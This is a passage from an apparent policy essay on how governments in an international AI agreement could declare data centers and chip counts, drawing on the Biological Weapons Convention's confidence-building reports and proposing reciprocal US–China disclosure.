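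A threshold of 10 MW roughly matches the smallest data center that outsiders can reliably find when nobody is hiding it. A government could promise to list every cluster above 16 chips, but others could rarely prove that it had left one out. A range such as 95,000 to 105,000 is better than "about 100,000" for declaring the number of chips at each site, because everyone can agree on which counts would fall outside it. A government unwilling to publish its military sites could publish a cryptographic hash of the full list and reveal entries later.

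Japan has encouraged members of the Biological Weapons Convention to start with a single form and add others over time. The same approach would suit a country with a small staff and many data centers, provided that each partial list stated which category of data centers it covered in full. If a list claimed to cover only "some of our data centers", leaving one out would not make it incomplete.

Someone would also have to read the declarations. In the survey of biological officials, 77% saw value in discussing the reports together. Governments in an AI agreement could meet every year to do this, with written questions and published answers. They should also publish as much of their declarations as possible. About 65% of the biological reports filed by August 2025 were open only to other governments, so independent researchers could not check them. Researchers could compare a public list of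 data centers with satellite images and company announcements.

A country that published a list unilaterally would still give rivals information without getting any in return. The United States could limit what it gives away by first publishing its large commercial sites, many of which researchers have already mapped, and offering to add the military ones if China did the same.
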